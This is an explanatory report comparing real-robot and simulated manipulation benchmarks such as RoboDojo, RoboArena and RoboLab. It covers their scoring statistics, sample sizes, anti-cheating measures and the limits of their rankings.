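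RoboChallenge publishes videos of its trials, so outsiders can check the scores. PRM-as-a-Judge's *Leaderboard* (2026) rescores these videos with an automatic judge. Rescoring can reveal errors in the original scores, but not which program was controlling the robot.

### RoboDojo's five abilities

*RoboDojo* (July 2026) combines 42 simulated tasks with 18 tasks on real robots, all of which have two arms. Robocurve later reused some of its tasks to test language models that control robots. The simulated tasks are divided among five abilities, and the table gives the best policy's success rate on each one:

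| Ability | Tasks | Example | Best policy | Expert people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 12 | Do a familiar task with new objects, lighting and clutter | 9.3% (Spatial Forcing) | 87.8% |
| Precision | 8 | Insert tubes into narrow holes | 12.0% (X-VLA) | 64.0% |
| Long tasks | 8 | Sort several objects into different places | 14.9% (Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA) | 74.3% |
| Memory | 6 | Pick the object that matches one seen earlier on a conveyor | 12.1% (Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA) | 74.3% |
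| Open instructions | 8 | Pick up an object that wasn't a target in training | 1.7% (π0.5) | 79.8% |

The developers trained and tested 30 policies. Each task had 100 training recordings, except those with open instructions, which had none. Most policies had 150 trials per task, or 6,300 each. The overall score is the average of the scores for the five abilities, so the 12 generalization tasks together count as much as the 6 memory tasks. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA came first with 8.8%, followed by Spatial Forcing with 8.0% and π0.5 with 6.9%.

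For comparison, three people controlled the simulated robot through virtual reality equipment, with the same time limits and success criteria as the policies, and succeeded in 76% of trials. Each had more than 1,000 hours of practice and had helped make the training recordings, so this is an expert success rate. Their results show that most of the tasks are feasible, so impossible tasks alone don't explain the policies' low scores.

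Half of the generalization trials use the standard scene, and the other half change the objects, background and lighting and add as many as 25 pieces of clutter. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA had the highest progress score in the standard scene, 22.0, but scored only 1.6 in the changed scenes. Spatial Forcing, a version of π0.5 with extra training on spatial relationships, fell from 21.3 to 7.0. It lost a slightly smaller share of its score than π0.5 did, so the extra training probably helped, but 7.0 is still very low.

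Many policies also failed to check their own progress. In a task with a key, they often made the insertion movement even though they had not lined the key up with the lock.

### The same policies on three real robots

RoboDojo's real-robot tests use the ARX X5, the Piper and the Piper X. Each robot has its own six tasks, and each policy gets ten trials per task, for 60 trials per robot and 180 in total. A frame fixes the positions of the arms, cameras and lights. Operators restore the scenes by matching photographs, as on RoboChallenge. Three people score each video without knowing which policy was running.

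The table shows success rates for the ten policies that took both tests:

| Policy | Simulation | ARX X5 | Piper | Piper X | All real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 6.9% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 12.8% |
| InternVLA-A1 | 1.1% | 3.3% | 18.3% | 0% | 7.2% |
| GalaxeaVLA | 3.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 4.2% | 8.3% | 3.3% | 0% | 3.9% |
| X-VLA | 6.5% | 1.7% | 8.3% | 0% | 3.3% |
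| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 1.7% | 3.3% | 0% | 1.7% |
| π0 | 1.5% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| StarVLA-α | 3.2% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0.1% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% | 0.6% |
| DM0 | 0.05% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Expert people | 76.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The developers tested three of the policies three times each to see how repeatable the results were. Each policy's overall success rate had a standard deviation, or typical distance from its average, of 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points. π0.5's lead of more than five points over InternVLA-A1 is large by comparison, but GalaxeaVLA, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and X-VLA are only about a point apart, so their order could easily change in another run. Results for single tasks are much less reliable. On a task of putting something in a safe, π0.5's success rate had a standard deviation of 23 points across the three runs.

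The simulated and real rankings agree only partly. The rank correlation between the simulated and real success rates in the table is about 0.63, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. Most of the agreement comes from π0.5 at the top and Spirit and DM0 at the bottom. Among the other seven policies, the correlation is about −0.1. InternVLA-A1, for example, came last of the seven in simulation but first on the real robots.

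This doesn't show that the simulator is inaccurate, because the real tasks aren't copies of the simulated ones. Seven policies are also too few to measure a correlation precisely, and all of them did badly on the real robots. But someone who wants to use one of these policies on a real robot shouldn't rely on the simulated scores to choose among the middle-ranked ones.

DM0 scored 37.3% on RoboChallenge's Table30 but failed all 180 of RoboDojo's real trials, often moving so erratically that the operators had to watch for safety problems. RoboDojo is harder, as π0.5's lower score there suggests. But RoboDojo's developers also trained the launch policies themselves, whereas RoboChallenge's entrants usually train their own. DM0's failures could therefore partly reflect how the RoboDojo team trained the model or connected it to the robots. Dexmal itself had taken first place on RoboDojo by late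 August 2026, according to 雷峰网's *没有全科优秀，具身模型别想进入百万小时*.

RoboDojo has stricter rules than RoboChallenge for its official ranking. Entrants must test on all three robots and publish the exact model they used, along with the code for training and running it. The organizers also test each entry on hidden arrangements and disqualify it if its success rate there differs significantly from its public result. No company may fund or help run the official tests. These rules make cheating harder, but companies that don't want to publish their models can't enter the official ranking. They can still use the tests privately or appear on a separate list of unverified results.

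### Dividing by the human score

If two laboratories test different policies on different robots, they can try to correct for the hardware by having people control the same robots. Suppose they get these results on the same tasks:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's success rate | 70% | 60% |
| People's success rate on the same robot | 95% | 70% |
| Policy ÷ people | 0.74 | 0.86 |

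A has the higher success rate, but B comes closer to what people can do with its robot. The correction reverses the order.

Dividing is exactly right if the robot makes some trials impossible for any controller and people succeed in all the rest. If B's gripper is too weak for 30% of the objects, only 70 of every 100 trials were possible, and B succeeded in 60 of those, or about 86%. A succeeded in 70 of its 95 possible trials, or about 74%, so B is the better policy.

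But people may also fail for reasons that don't affect the policy, such as a delay in the video link or awkward controls. Suppose B's robot can physically succeed in 95% of trials, but people operating it succeed in only 70% because the controls are clumsy. B's corrected score should be 60 ÷ 95, or 0.63, which puts it behind A. The correction therefore assumes that people had equally good controls and equal practice on both robots. It also assumes that they saw about as much of the scene as the policies did, since a person who can walk around the table may succeed in trials where the robot's cameras don't show enough of it.

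The human success rate is uncertain too. If the 70% comes from 14 successes in 20 trials, its 95% Wilson interval runs from 48% to 85%. If the human rate were 85%, B's corrected score would be 0.71, slightly below A's. A laboratory using this correction needs nearly as many human trials as policy trials.

The correction changes nothing on RoboDojo's real robots, because people succeeded in every trial. Their perfect scores show that all three robots can do their tasks, but not which robot makes the work harder. Their speed doesn't show this either, because they were quickest on the Piper X, where the policies did worst. The average training recording lasted 27 seconds on that robot, 36 on the Piper and 44 on the ARX X5. The policies may do worst on the Piper X because its body is harder for them to control or because its six tasks are harder. The developers would have to run the same tasks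 on all three robots to tell these explanations apart.

The correction makes a small difference in RoboDojo's simulated results. The best policies had almost the same success rate on memory (12.1%) as on precision (12.0%), but people found precision harder, so dividing by the human scores gives 0.16 for memory and 0.19 for precision. The virtual reality controls probably caused some of the human failures on precise tasks, so 0.19 is probably too high.

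### ManipulationNet: the same objects and any robot

Robotics researchers shared standard objects long before they shared robots. The best-known collection is the YCB Object and Model Set, introduced in 2015 by researchers at Yale, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. It is a kit of physical objects with matching digital models, so laboratories can use the same items in real and simulated tests. Researchers have since written procedures that use it to test grasping, robot hands, assembly and Rubik's cube solving.

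Identical objects don't guarantee comparable results. Six Degrees of Robotics' *Robot Dexterity Has a Benchmarking Problem* distinguishes between rebuilding another laboratory's setup, getting its system to run and getting the same results. A shared set of objects helps mainly with rebuilding the setup. Two laboratories can still place the objects differently, allow different numbers of attempts or disagree about what counts as a successful grasp.

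In *ManipulationNet*, Chen, Kimble and colleagues (2026) try to solve this by combining standard objects with central checking. They want a benchmark to be realistic, accessible and authentic. Authentic here means that everyone does the same task under the same rules and reports the results honestly. They think earlier benchmarks each lacked one of these qualities. Anyone can use an object set on a real robot, but nobody checks the result. Competitions check results on real robots, but only for the teams that can attend. Simulations are open to everyone and easy to control, but they aren't fully realistic.

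A ManipulationNet team receives or prints the objects, sets up its own robot and points a separate camera at the scene. When the team starts the recording program, a central server immediately registers the trial. Each team has a limited number of trials in a given period, so it can't keep filming until one succeeds, as teams in Holson's video contest could.

The server then sends a random one-time code, which the team must show to the camera to prove that the recording was made after the trial began. During the trial, the server requests certain video frames at random moments. The team's computer immediately replies with a hash of each one, a short string calculated from the file that would change if anyone altered even one byte. At the end, the computer sends a hash of the whole video before uploading it. Before scoring the trial, judges check the code, recalculate the hashes and compare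 the video with the log of events. The hashes are small and arrive during the trial, so a team with a slow connection can upload the video later without weakening the check.

These steps make it very hard to submit an old or edited video, but they don't show that the robot was working autonomously, because someone off camera could be controlling it. RoboChallenge has the same weakness.

The first tasks mostly test one skill at a time, so that the cause of a failure is easier to find:

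- *Inserting pegs.* Steel pegs of five shapes go into a transparent board. The gap between peg and hole ranges from 3 millimeters down to 0.02, and the transparent material makes the holes hard for cameras to see.
- *Routing cables.* The robot threads a cable through clips on a board. The server sends the required route during the test, so the team can't prepare for that particular one.
- *Clearing clutter.* The robot picks up five objects one by one. They come from a selection of 16 YCB objects, and an operator arranges them to match a picture from the server.
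- *Following instructions.* The robot rearranges household objects or builds structures from colored blocks. The physical movements are fairly easy, so failures are more likely to come from misunderstanding the request.

ManipulationNet's rankings compare complete robot systems. A team with a precise industrial arm and force sensors has an advantage at inserting pegs over a team with a cheap arm, even if the first team's policy is worse. The rankings are therefore useful to someone choosing a complete robot, but much less useful to someone choosing a policy for a robot they already own. Human reference scores could help, although they would have the problems described above. Chen and colleagues' preliminary results don't yet rank generalist policies, because they come from methods built for individual tasks.

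### Copying the whole workstation

Laboratories can also build identical test stations. *UMI-Bench 1.0* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) specifies the table, arm, gripper and wrist camera so that other teams can build the same setup and test as often as they like. The benchmark is for policies trained on data from the Universal Manipulation Interface, a handheld gripper with a camera that people use to record tasks without a robot. It has ten tasks with 50 trials each. Operators place the objects using a transparent board printed with a grid of 5-centimeter squares.

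UMI-Bench includes tests with objects and positions that weren't in the training data. Averaged over three policies, the progress score was 59.6 when both were familiar, 53.5 with new objects, 45.3 with new positions (or, in one task, a new turntable speed), and 40.2 with both changes. A policy that does well in familiar arrangements may therefore do much worse when someone moves the objects. Table30's scores don't measure this drop because its test scenes come from the same set of recordings as its training data.

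π0.5 had the highest average progress score, 55.8, compared with 48.9 for π0 and 40.6 for DreamZero, a world action model. The order varied by task. DreamZero was the best at packing objects and carrying the basket with two arms, completing the task in 52% of trials, against 40% for π0.5. None of the three ever completed the stamping task or the long rearrangement task.

### Queues, costs and narrow tests

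Entrants who use hosted robots don't have to buy one, but training can still be expensive. Yakefu and colleagues needed about a day on a computer with eight graphics cards to train a policy for one Table30 task. Training a separate policy for each of the 30 tasks would take about 240 days on a single card.

Entrants may also have to wait hours or days while RoboChallenge's staff schedule each test by hand and prepare the objects. The wait matters little for a finished policy, but it is a serious obstacle for a team that wants to change its policy and test again the same afternoon. The trials themselves can be quick. RoboDojo's team ran all 180 real trials of π0.5 in 202 minutes, or 67 seconds per trial including the reset. The policy ran on the same local network as the robots. An entrant on another continent would have longer network delays, which could lower the score of a policy that has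 to react quickly.

Fixed robots also limit who can take part. A test on an arm with a simple gripper can't measure what a policy for a humanoid with five-fingered hands can do. ManipulationNet would accept that humanoid, but its result would depend on the quality of its hands as well as its policy. RoboArena doesn't use fixed scenes and relies instead on many comparisons in different laboratories.

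Someone choosing a policy for a common robot arm at a table will get better evidence from RoboChallenge and RoboDojo than from ManipulationNet or a developer's own tests. RoboDojo's results are easier to trust because outsiders can rerun the published models, although RoboDojo's own team had trained the ones available at launch. RoboChallenge has more single-arm tasks and runs more trials per policy on real robots. Neither benchmark gives much evidence of how a policy would perform on a different robot or in a cluttered kitchen.

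A contest in Shanghai in November 2026 went further and gave every finalist the same robot and the same base model. 智东西 reports that 1,855 teams entered and 15 reached the final after a simulated round. The finalists had 48 hours to adapt a model called LingBot-VLA 2.0 to three tasks on the Cobot Magic, including picking up fruit and vegetables. The organizers supplied 647 recordings, but these left out some items, such as star fruit, so teams had to record more themselves. One team added over 100 recordings and did no better than in its first round, because the new recordings didn't match the test closely enough. With the robot and base model fixed, the ranking mainly compared how well teams collected data and adapted the model. That makes it useful for judging developers, but it can't show which base model is best.

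## RoboArena: comparing two policies at a time in many laboratories

Unlike RoboChallenge and RoboDojo, RoboArena lets evaluators in many laboratories choose their own scenes and tasks. It requires only that the two policies in each comparison start from the same conditions. Atreya and colleagues modeled it on Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer.

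### One comparison, step by step

In one of the comparisons from 2025, the robot had to put some tape in a drawer. Every comparison follows the same steps:

1. The evaluator's computer asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and sends only their network addresses, without their names.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene, for example by moving the robot to a new spot and putting different objects in front of it, and writes an instruction.
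3. Policy A controls the robot until it finishes the task or runs out of time.
4. The evaluator puts everything back as closely as possible and runs policy B.
5. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which one they preferred and explains why in their own words.

The evaluator in the tape comparison gave one policy 100 points and the other 50, and preferred the first. But in 11% of comparisons, the evaluator preferred one policy despite equal scores, or preferred the one with the lower score. In one case, both policies took an object out of a bowl and got full marks, but the evaluator preferred the one that set it down next to the bowl because that seemed more natural. An automatic checker like BEHAVIOR's would miss this difference unless someone had written a condition for it.

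Conditions can differ between laboratories as long as each laboratory tests both policies in a pair under the same conditions, because the result depends on the difference between the two policies. Suppose policy A would score 80 in a bright laboratory and 50 in a dim one, and policy B would score 70 and 40. If one laboratory tested only A in dim light and another tested only B in bright light, B would look 20 points better. If each laboratory tested both, A would be 10 points ahead in each.

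This works less well when a condition affects the two policies differently. If dim light hurts only A, the winner depends on the laboratory, and the ranking depends on how many comparisons took place in dim rooms. RoboArena collects comparisons from many places so that no single room has much influence.

### Turning wins into a ranking

A policy's share of wins isn't a fair measure by itself, because some policies face stronger opponents than others. The *Bradley-Terry model* corrects for this by giving each policy a strength, θ, and assuming that

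p(A beats B) = σ(θA − θB), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any difference in strength into a probability of winning. If A has a strength of 1.0 and B has 0.2, the difference is 0.8 and A should win 69% of their comparisons. If C has a strength of −0.5, B should beat C 67% of the time and A should beat C 82% of the time. The model makes this last prediction even if A and C have never been compared directly.

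A computer finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. If A and B were the only policies and A had won 69 of 100 comparisons, the estimated difference in strength would be ln(69 ÷ 31), or 0.80. The statistician Roger Davidson extended the model with a parameter for ties. The Elo system, which comes from chess, uses the same formula for the probability of winning but adjusts the two players' ratings after each result, so the final ratings depend partly on the order of the comparisons.

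The predictions depend only on differences in strength, so adding 5 to every θ would leave them unchanged. A high strength therefore doesn't show how often a policy completes a task.

### When tasks differ in difficulty

The basic model assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions, but RoboArena's tasks range from very easy to nearly impossible. Suppose policy A beats policy B 75% of the time on tasks of medium difficulty, which gives a difference of 1.10. A is compared with C only on tasks that almost every policy fails. The evaluators have little basis for choosing between them and prefer A 52% of the time, which gives a difference of 0.08. The model then estimates that C would beat B 73% of the time, even if C is the worst of the three.

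The server assigns policies at random, so such imbalances tend to even out over hundreds of comparisons, but they matter more for a new policy that has had only a dozen.

Atreya and colleagues therefore developed a task-aware version. It sorts the comparisons into groups of varying difficulty and estimates how likely each policy is to solve a task in each group:

q(A, t) = σ(θA + ψ(A, t) − τₜ)

Here τₜ is the difficulty of group t, and ψ(A, t) is positive if A is unusually good at that kind of task. The probability that A wins is the chance that A solves the task and B doesn't, averaged over the groups:

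p(A beats B) = Σ νₜ × q(A, t) × (1 − q(B, t))

where νₜ is the share of comparisons in group t. The table shows what happens if A has a strength of 1, B has a strength of 0 and neither has a specialty:

| Task | A solves it | B solves it | Only A solves it | Only B solves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (τ = −3) | 98% | 95% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Medium (τ = 0.5) | 62% | 38% | 39% | 14% |
| Hard (τ = 4) | 4.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 1.7% |

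In every row, A is about 2.7 times as likely as B to be the only policy that succeeds. But only one policy succeeds in about one comparison in 16 on the easy and hard tasks, compared with more than half on the medium task. A near-even record on very hard tasks is therefore weak evidence that two policies are equally good.

The method infers the groups from the preferences alone, without task descriptions. It alternates between estimating which group each comparison belongs to and adjusting the strengths to fit. By default it uses 60 groups, which for seven policies means more than 500 adjustable numbers. With only about 600 comparisons, it could easily fit noise in the data, so it penalizes large strengths and specialties.

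*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer network in which evaluators rate the difficulty of each task from 1 to 10. A model combines these ratings with the record of which policies succeeded, lowering its estimate of a task's difficulty when both policies succeed and raising it when both fail. The success rate was 30.7% on tasks rated 1 to 4 and 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10, so success or failure almost never distinguished two policies on the hardest tasks.

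### The 2025 study

Atreya and colleagues tested seven policies at seven universities. All the policies were trained on DROID, a large public collection of robot recordings. Two were versions of π0. The other five started from PaliGemma, a vision-language model, and differed mainly in how they represented movements. Evaluators made 612 comparisons across dozens of scenes.

To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on the same task after each comparison, for a total of 612 × 7 = 4,284 episodes. The researchers ranked the policies by their average progress scores across all these episodes and called this reference ranking the "oracle". π0-FAST, a version of π0, came first, and PG-Bin, which represents movements in the simplest way, came last by a wide margin.

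The researchers then compared RoboArena with a conventional test of 17 fixed tasks, in which each policy had 44 episodes. They used two measures that the developers of SimplerEnv had used to compare simulated results with real ones. The *Pearson correlation* shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If x and y are a policy's scores on the test and in the reference, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies,

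r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

A value of 1 means that the scores lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

The *mean maximum rank violation* measures how serious the ranking errors are. For each policy, the researchers look at all the other policies that the test puts on the wrong side of it, and take the largest gap in reference score. They then average these gaps over all policies, counting zero for a policy with no errors. A small example shows how the two measures work:

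| | Reference score | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 50 | 45 | 60 |
| Policy B | 45 | 50 | 40 |
| Policy C | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | | 3.3 | 10 |

Each test puts one pair in the wrong order. Test 1 swaps A and B, which are 5 points apart in the reference, so its rank violation is (5 + 5 + 0) ÷ 3 = 3.3. Test 2 swaps B and C, which are 15 points apart, so its rank violation is (0 + 15 + 15) ÷ 3 = 10.

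RoboArena came much closer to the reference ranking than the conventional test did, whichever method the researchers used to combine the results:

| Method | Pearson correlation | Mean maximum rank violation |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional test | 0.69 | 13% |
| RoboArena, Elo | 0.90 | 5.7% |
| RoboArena, Bradley-Terry | 0.97 | 2.7% |
| RoboArena, task-aware | 0.98 | 1.8% |
| RoboArena, average progress score | 0.98 | 1.1% |

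The high correlations are limited evidence of a correct ranking, because PG-Bin was so much worse than the other policies. In a later analysis of RoboArena data, *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) gives average progress scores of 35% to 46% for six of these policies and 5% for PG-Bin. A test that put PG-Bin last but ranked the other six in reverse order could still reach a correlation of 0.89. The low rank violations are better evidence that RoboArena got the larger differences right. They don't show that it ordered the middle policies correctly, since four of these were within three points of each other and swapping them would hardly change the measure.

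PG-Bin also affects the finding that rankings were already good after about 100 comparisons. With seven policies, each appears in about 29 of those comparisons. That is enough to identify a very weak policy, but not to separate two policies that win about equally often. Nguyen and colleagues, who ranked eight systems, needed about 1,000 randomly assigned comparisons to reach roughly 90% agreement with their final ranking. When their server prioritized the most uncertain pairs, 400 to 500 comparisons were enough.

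The single ranking also hides how a policy's performance varies between kinds of task. Atreya and colleagues used a language model to summarize the evaluators' comments on each policy. According to the summary, π0-FAST did well at picking up objects, sorting and folding cloth, but often lost to other policies at using tools and at opening and closing things. It also moved when an evaluator told it to do nothing.

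### Did the reference ranking favor RoboArena?

The reference ranking came from the same tasks, rooms and evaluators as RoboArena's comparisons, which gave RoboArena an advantage. If the evaluators happened to choose many tasks that suited π0-FAST, it would place higher in both rankings. The conventional test used different tasks, so its ranking could differ from the reference even if it measured performance on those tasks perfectly.

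The 612 comparisons also supplied 1,224 of the 4,284 reference episodes, or 29%. The average progress score has a further advantage because the reference is an average of progress scores. This probably explains why the average score had a lower rank violation than the task-aware model.

The conventional test was also smaller, with 308 episodes. But random samples of RoboArena's data gave better rankings even with the same number of episodes, so size alone doesn't explain the gap.

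A stronger check would build the reference with data from some universities and the ranking with data from the others. If RoboArena still did much better than the conventional test, shared tasks and rooms couldn't be the reason.

Simulated benchmarks give some outside support to RoboArena's ranking. *MESA* (2026) ranks four of the same types of policy in the same order, except that the middle two are reversed. However, its developers had retrained the policies on simulated data. The versions trained on real robots, which are the kind RoboArena tests, succeeded too rarely in MESA to be ranked. NVIDIA also reports a strong correlation between RoboArena's scores and results on RoboLab, its own simulated benchmark.

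Still, RoboArena's reference matches the purpose of a generalist policy better than the conventional test does. Someone who wants a robot to handle unfamiliar tasks in unfamiliar rooms should care more about its performance on hundreds of varied instructions than on 17 fixed tasks. The study shows that a small fixed test can be a poor guide to that broader performance, but it probably overstates RoboArena's advantage.

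### Unfinished evaluations in 2026

RoboArena depends on volunteers and rewards them with credits. For each comparison a team runs, it can request one comparison of its own policy against another. The team does about as much work as it would testing its policy in its own laboratory, but gets results from many laboratories. Some universities also donate evaluations for teams without a robot.

In June 2026, Pertsch wrote in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that RoboArena's organizers had seen "some evidence of benchmark manipulation", partly thanks to reports from other researchers, and had taken steps to protect the benchmark. Paxton explains in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* that some teams had volunteered to evaluate policies but often didn't complete all their assigned evaluations.

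Results that go missing at random only make the ranking less precise. But if evaluators are more likely to stop when a particular policy is losing, the missing results can bias the ranking in that policy's favor. Suppose two equally good policies meet 100 times and each wins 50. If 20 of the first policy's losses are never submitted, its record becomes 50 wins and 30 losses. The Bradley-Terry model would then put it 0.51 ahead, which is more than the gap between second and ninth place in the ranking below.

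Hiding the policies' names doesn't fully prevent this. In the 2025 design, teams run their policies on their own servers, and the evaluator receives the servers' addresses. A team could recognize its own address or notice its server receiving requests during the evaluation. An unfinished evaluation doesn't prove cheating, because the central server also cancels a session if the evaluator's program crashes or loses its connection.

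The organizers responded partly by marking leaderboard policies that had few comparisons. The markers show which scores are imprecise, but they can't correct a bias, because a policy with hundreds of comparisons can still be missing many of its losses. Publishing how many assigned sessions each laboratory completed, and for which policies, would make such a bias easier to detect.

Atreya and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they hadn't tested how well RoboArena would resist dishonest evaluators. Nguyen and colleagues avoid some of the problem by hiring up to 30 full-time operators, who don't need to earn credits for their own policies. They also argue that volunteers are hard to rely on over the long term. But hiring operators makes the ranking depend more on the organization that employs them, whereas RoboArena spreads the work over many independent laboratories.

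### The leaderboard and its sample sizes

RoboArena's dataset has grown considerably since the first study. Atreya and colleagues released data in August 2025 and February 2026, and Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) lists 3,883 sessions with 10,783 episodes as of July 2026.

The leaderboard now uses the Bradley-Terry model with Davidson's extension for ties. In October 2026 Badithela and colleagues published scores for 15 policies calculated by the same method. They include some that RoboArena later removed for having too few evaluations, and don't include the Spirit VLA, which Paxton saw competing for first place with low confidence in June. The table shows nine of the 15:

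| Rank | Policy | Strength | Average progress | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DreamZero | 1.23 ± 0.31 | 61% | 58 |
| 2 | π0.5 | 0.64 ± 0.14 | 48% | 564 |
| 3 | π0-FAST | 0.50 ± 0.13 | 46% | 739 |
| 4 | FB-195k | 0.43 ± 0.74 | 48% | 8 |
| 6 | PG-FSQ | 0.28 ± 0.13 | 42% | 762 |
| 7 | PG-Flow | 0.26 ± 0.13 | 40% | 751 |
| 9 | PG-FAST | 0.18 ± 0.13 | 43% | 951 |
| 12 | π0 | −0.14 ± 0.13 | 35% | 1,009 |
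| 15 | PG-Bin | −3.53 ± 0.23 | 5% | 629 |

Given its lead over π0.5, DreamZero should win about 64% of their comparisons, excluding ties. DreamZero had only 58 comparisons in total, but its lead is fairly large compared with the stated uncertainty. FB-195k's fourth place means very little, because it had only eight comparisons and its range runs from −0.31 to 1.17, which extends from below π0's score to just under DreamZero's.

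π0.5's lead over π0-FAST is much smaller. A difference of 0.14 means winning about 53% of the time, and confirming an advantage that small would take roughly 1,700 direct comparisons. PG-Flow ranks above PG-FAST although PG-FAST made slightly more progress on average, so the order of these two depends on whether readers care more about preferences or progress.

Badithela and colleagues criticize the Bradley-Terry model because it always produces a complete ranking, even when the data can't support one. Among the seven original policies, two pairs of adjacent policies swapped places when the number of trials rose from 2,450 to 5,106. Such swaps aren't surprising for policies that are nearly equal, but a reader who saw only the ranks wouldn't know that the order was uncertain.

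Their alternative, AnyRank, ranks two policies only when the evidence is strong enough, and keeps the chance of even one mistake in the whole ranking below 10%. Seven policies form 21 pairs. The simplest way to stay under that limit is to give each pair an equal share of the 10%, just under 0.5%, but then every decision takes many trials. AnyRank also starts with a share for each pair, but when it decides a pair, it passes that share on to the undecided pairs. It also runs more trials of the policies that are hard to separate. In their experiments, AnyRank needed up to 50% fewer trials than the equal-shares method.

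With all available data, AnyRank put π0-FAST above PG-Flow, PG-Flow above π0, and π0 above PG-Bin. It couldn't separate the other three policies from π0-FAST or PG-Flow. Thousands of trials were therefore enough to find the largest differences among these seven policies, but not to rank them all.

In a smaller analysis of four policies, the leaderboard's method ranked PG-Flow above π0-FAST. Badithela and colleagues call this an error because AnyRank ranked them the other way round. But AnyRank compares average progress, whereas the leaderboard uses evaluators' preferences. Evaluators may have preferred the way PG-Flow moved even though it made less progress, so each ranking could be correct for what it measures.

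### One robot arm

All of RoboArena's laboratories use the DROID setup, which has a Franka Panda arm, a two-fingered gripper, a camera on the wrist and at least one more beside the robot. The setup stands on a movable desk, so evaluators can easily change the scene. Many universities already owned this setup, and public training data were available for it. Since both policies in a comparison run on the same robot, a worn motor or badly placed camera at one university affects both.

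The ranking says little about other robots, however. Nguyen and colleagues studied four: the Franka, a cheap arm called the SO-101, a pair of YAM arms and the Unitree G1 humanoid. They trained five VLAs on the same 100 recordings of each task and ran each one 25 times per task, with five tasks per robot. The table shows the average success rates on the two single arms:

| Policy | SO-101 | Franka |
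|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% | 42.4% |
| π0.5 | 77.6% | 84.0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59.2% | 54.4% |
| G0.5 | 40.0% | 16.0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8% | 40.8% |

GR00T N1.7 came first on the SO-101, but on the Franka its success rate was half that of π0.5. The rankings on the four robots had a Kendall's W of 0.24. This statistic is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four random rankings, so the overall agreement was no better than chance. Each robot had its own five tasks, so some of the disagreement may come from the tasks rather than the robots' bodies. With only five policies, the statistic is also imprecise.

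The same researchers ranked policies without extra training, as RoboArena does, using 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories. These rankings poorly predicted which policies did best after training on the new tasks. A laboratory that plans to record its own training data therefore shouldn't choose a policy by its RoboArena rank alone.

### Tasks that evaluators choose

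Evaluators choose the tasks, so developers don't know the instructions in advance and find it hard to prepare for the test. Evaluators can also choose harder tasks as policies improve. Harder tasks may lower a new policy's average progress score, but they affect its Bradley-Terry strength less because its opponents face the same tasks.

The mix of tasks in RoboArena depends on what evaluators have in their laboratories, what they find interesting and what they think a robot might manage. Paxton notes that the tasks are mostly picking things up and putting them down. A policy that is excellent at this but poor at wiping tables could rank above one that is good at both. The ranking would be accurate for the tasks people tried, but misleading for someone who wants a robot to wipe tables.

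Letting evaluators choose their own scenes and tasks also makes it hard to find out why a policy fails. To learn the effect of camera position, a researcher has to change only the camera, but RoboArena's evaluators often change the room, the objects and the instruction as well. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend smaller controlled tests for such questions.

A policy can rank high and still be unreliable. In the comparisons by Nguyen and colleagues, MolmoAct2 was the best VLA in all six task categories. Its expected score against an average opponent was between 58% and 77%, counting a tie as half a win. But it completed only 6% to 13% of the tasks in each category.

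## RoboLab: using simulation to predict and explain real performance

RoboArena's results rarely explain why a policy failed, but a simulator can repeat the same scene and move only the camera. NVIDIA released RoboLab in April 2026 to test policies built for real robots this way. It is meant to show how much a policy's simulated behavior reveals about the policy, and which outside factors, such as camera position or the wording of the instruction, affect that behavior most.

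### New scenes for policies trained on real robots

On LIBERO, a small model could score high because the test scenes were almost identical to the training scenes. RoboLab avoids this by testing policies trained on DROID's recordings of real robots and not on any data from the simulator. These policies have to apply what they learned from real camera images to simulated objects in new arrangements.

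The tests partly resemble the DROID data. The developers used an office-like background and placed the cameras where they are on a real DROID robot. *Asynchronous Robot Policies* (2026) counts 31 of the 120 tasks as well covered by DROID, meaning that at least 100 recordings match each one. These tasks, about a quarter of the total, involve a familiar activity in a new scene.

To make a scene, a person drags objects from a catalog of about 300 onto a simulated table. Each object has its own shape, mass and friction. The person then writes an instruction and chooses the robot, cameras and lighting. This takes minutes. A language model can also make a scene from a theme such as "messy counter". It plans the layout, for example an apple in a bowl, and a solver computes exact positions. The simulator then briefly applies gravity. If an object shifts by more than about 2 centimeters, the language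 model receives a description of the problem and revises the plan.

People made all 120 tasks in the published benchmark, RoboLab-120. Generated tasks still need human review. A language model checked 812 of these generated tasks and judged that the success conditions fully matched the instruction in 76%.

The tasks mostly involve picking up, placing, stacking or turning over rigid objects. The developers rate each task with a formula:

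difficulty = number of subtasks + weight of the hardest skill

The weight is 0 for recognizing objects, 1 for spatial reasoning, 2 for procedures such as stacking and 3 for turning objects over. A task with two subtasks that requires spatial reasoning scores 2 + 1 = 3. Scores up to 2 count as simple, 3 and 4 as moderate, and 5 or more as complex. This gives 64 simple, 39 moderate and 17 complex tasks.

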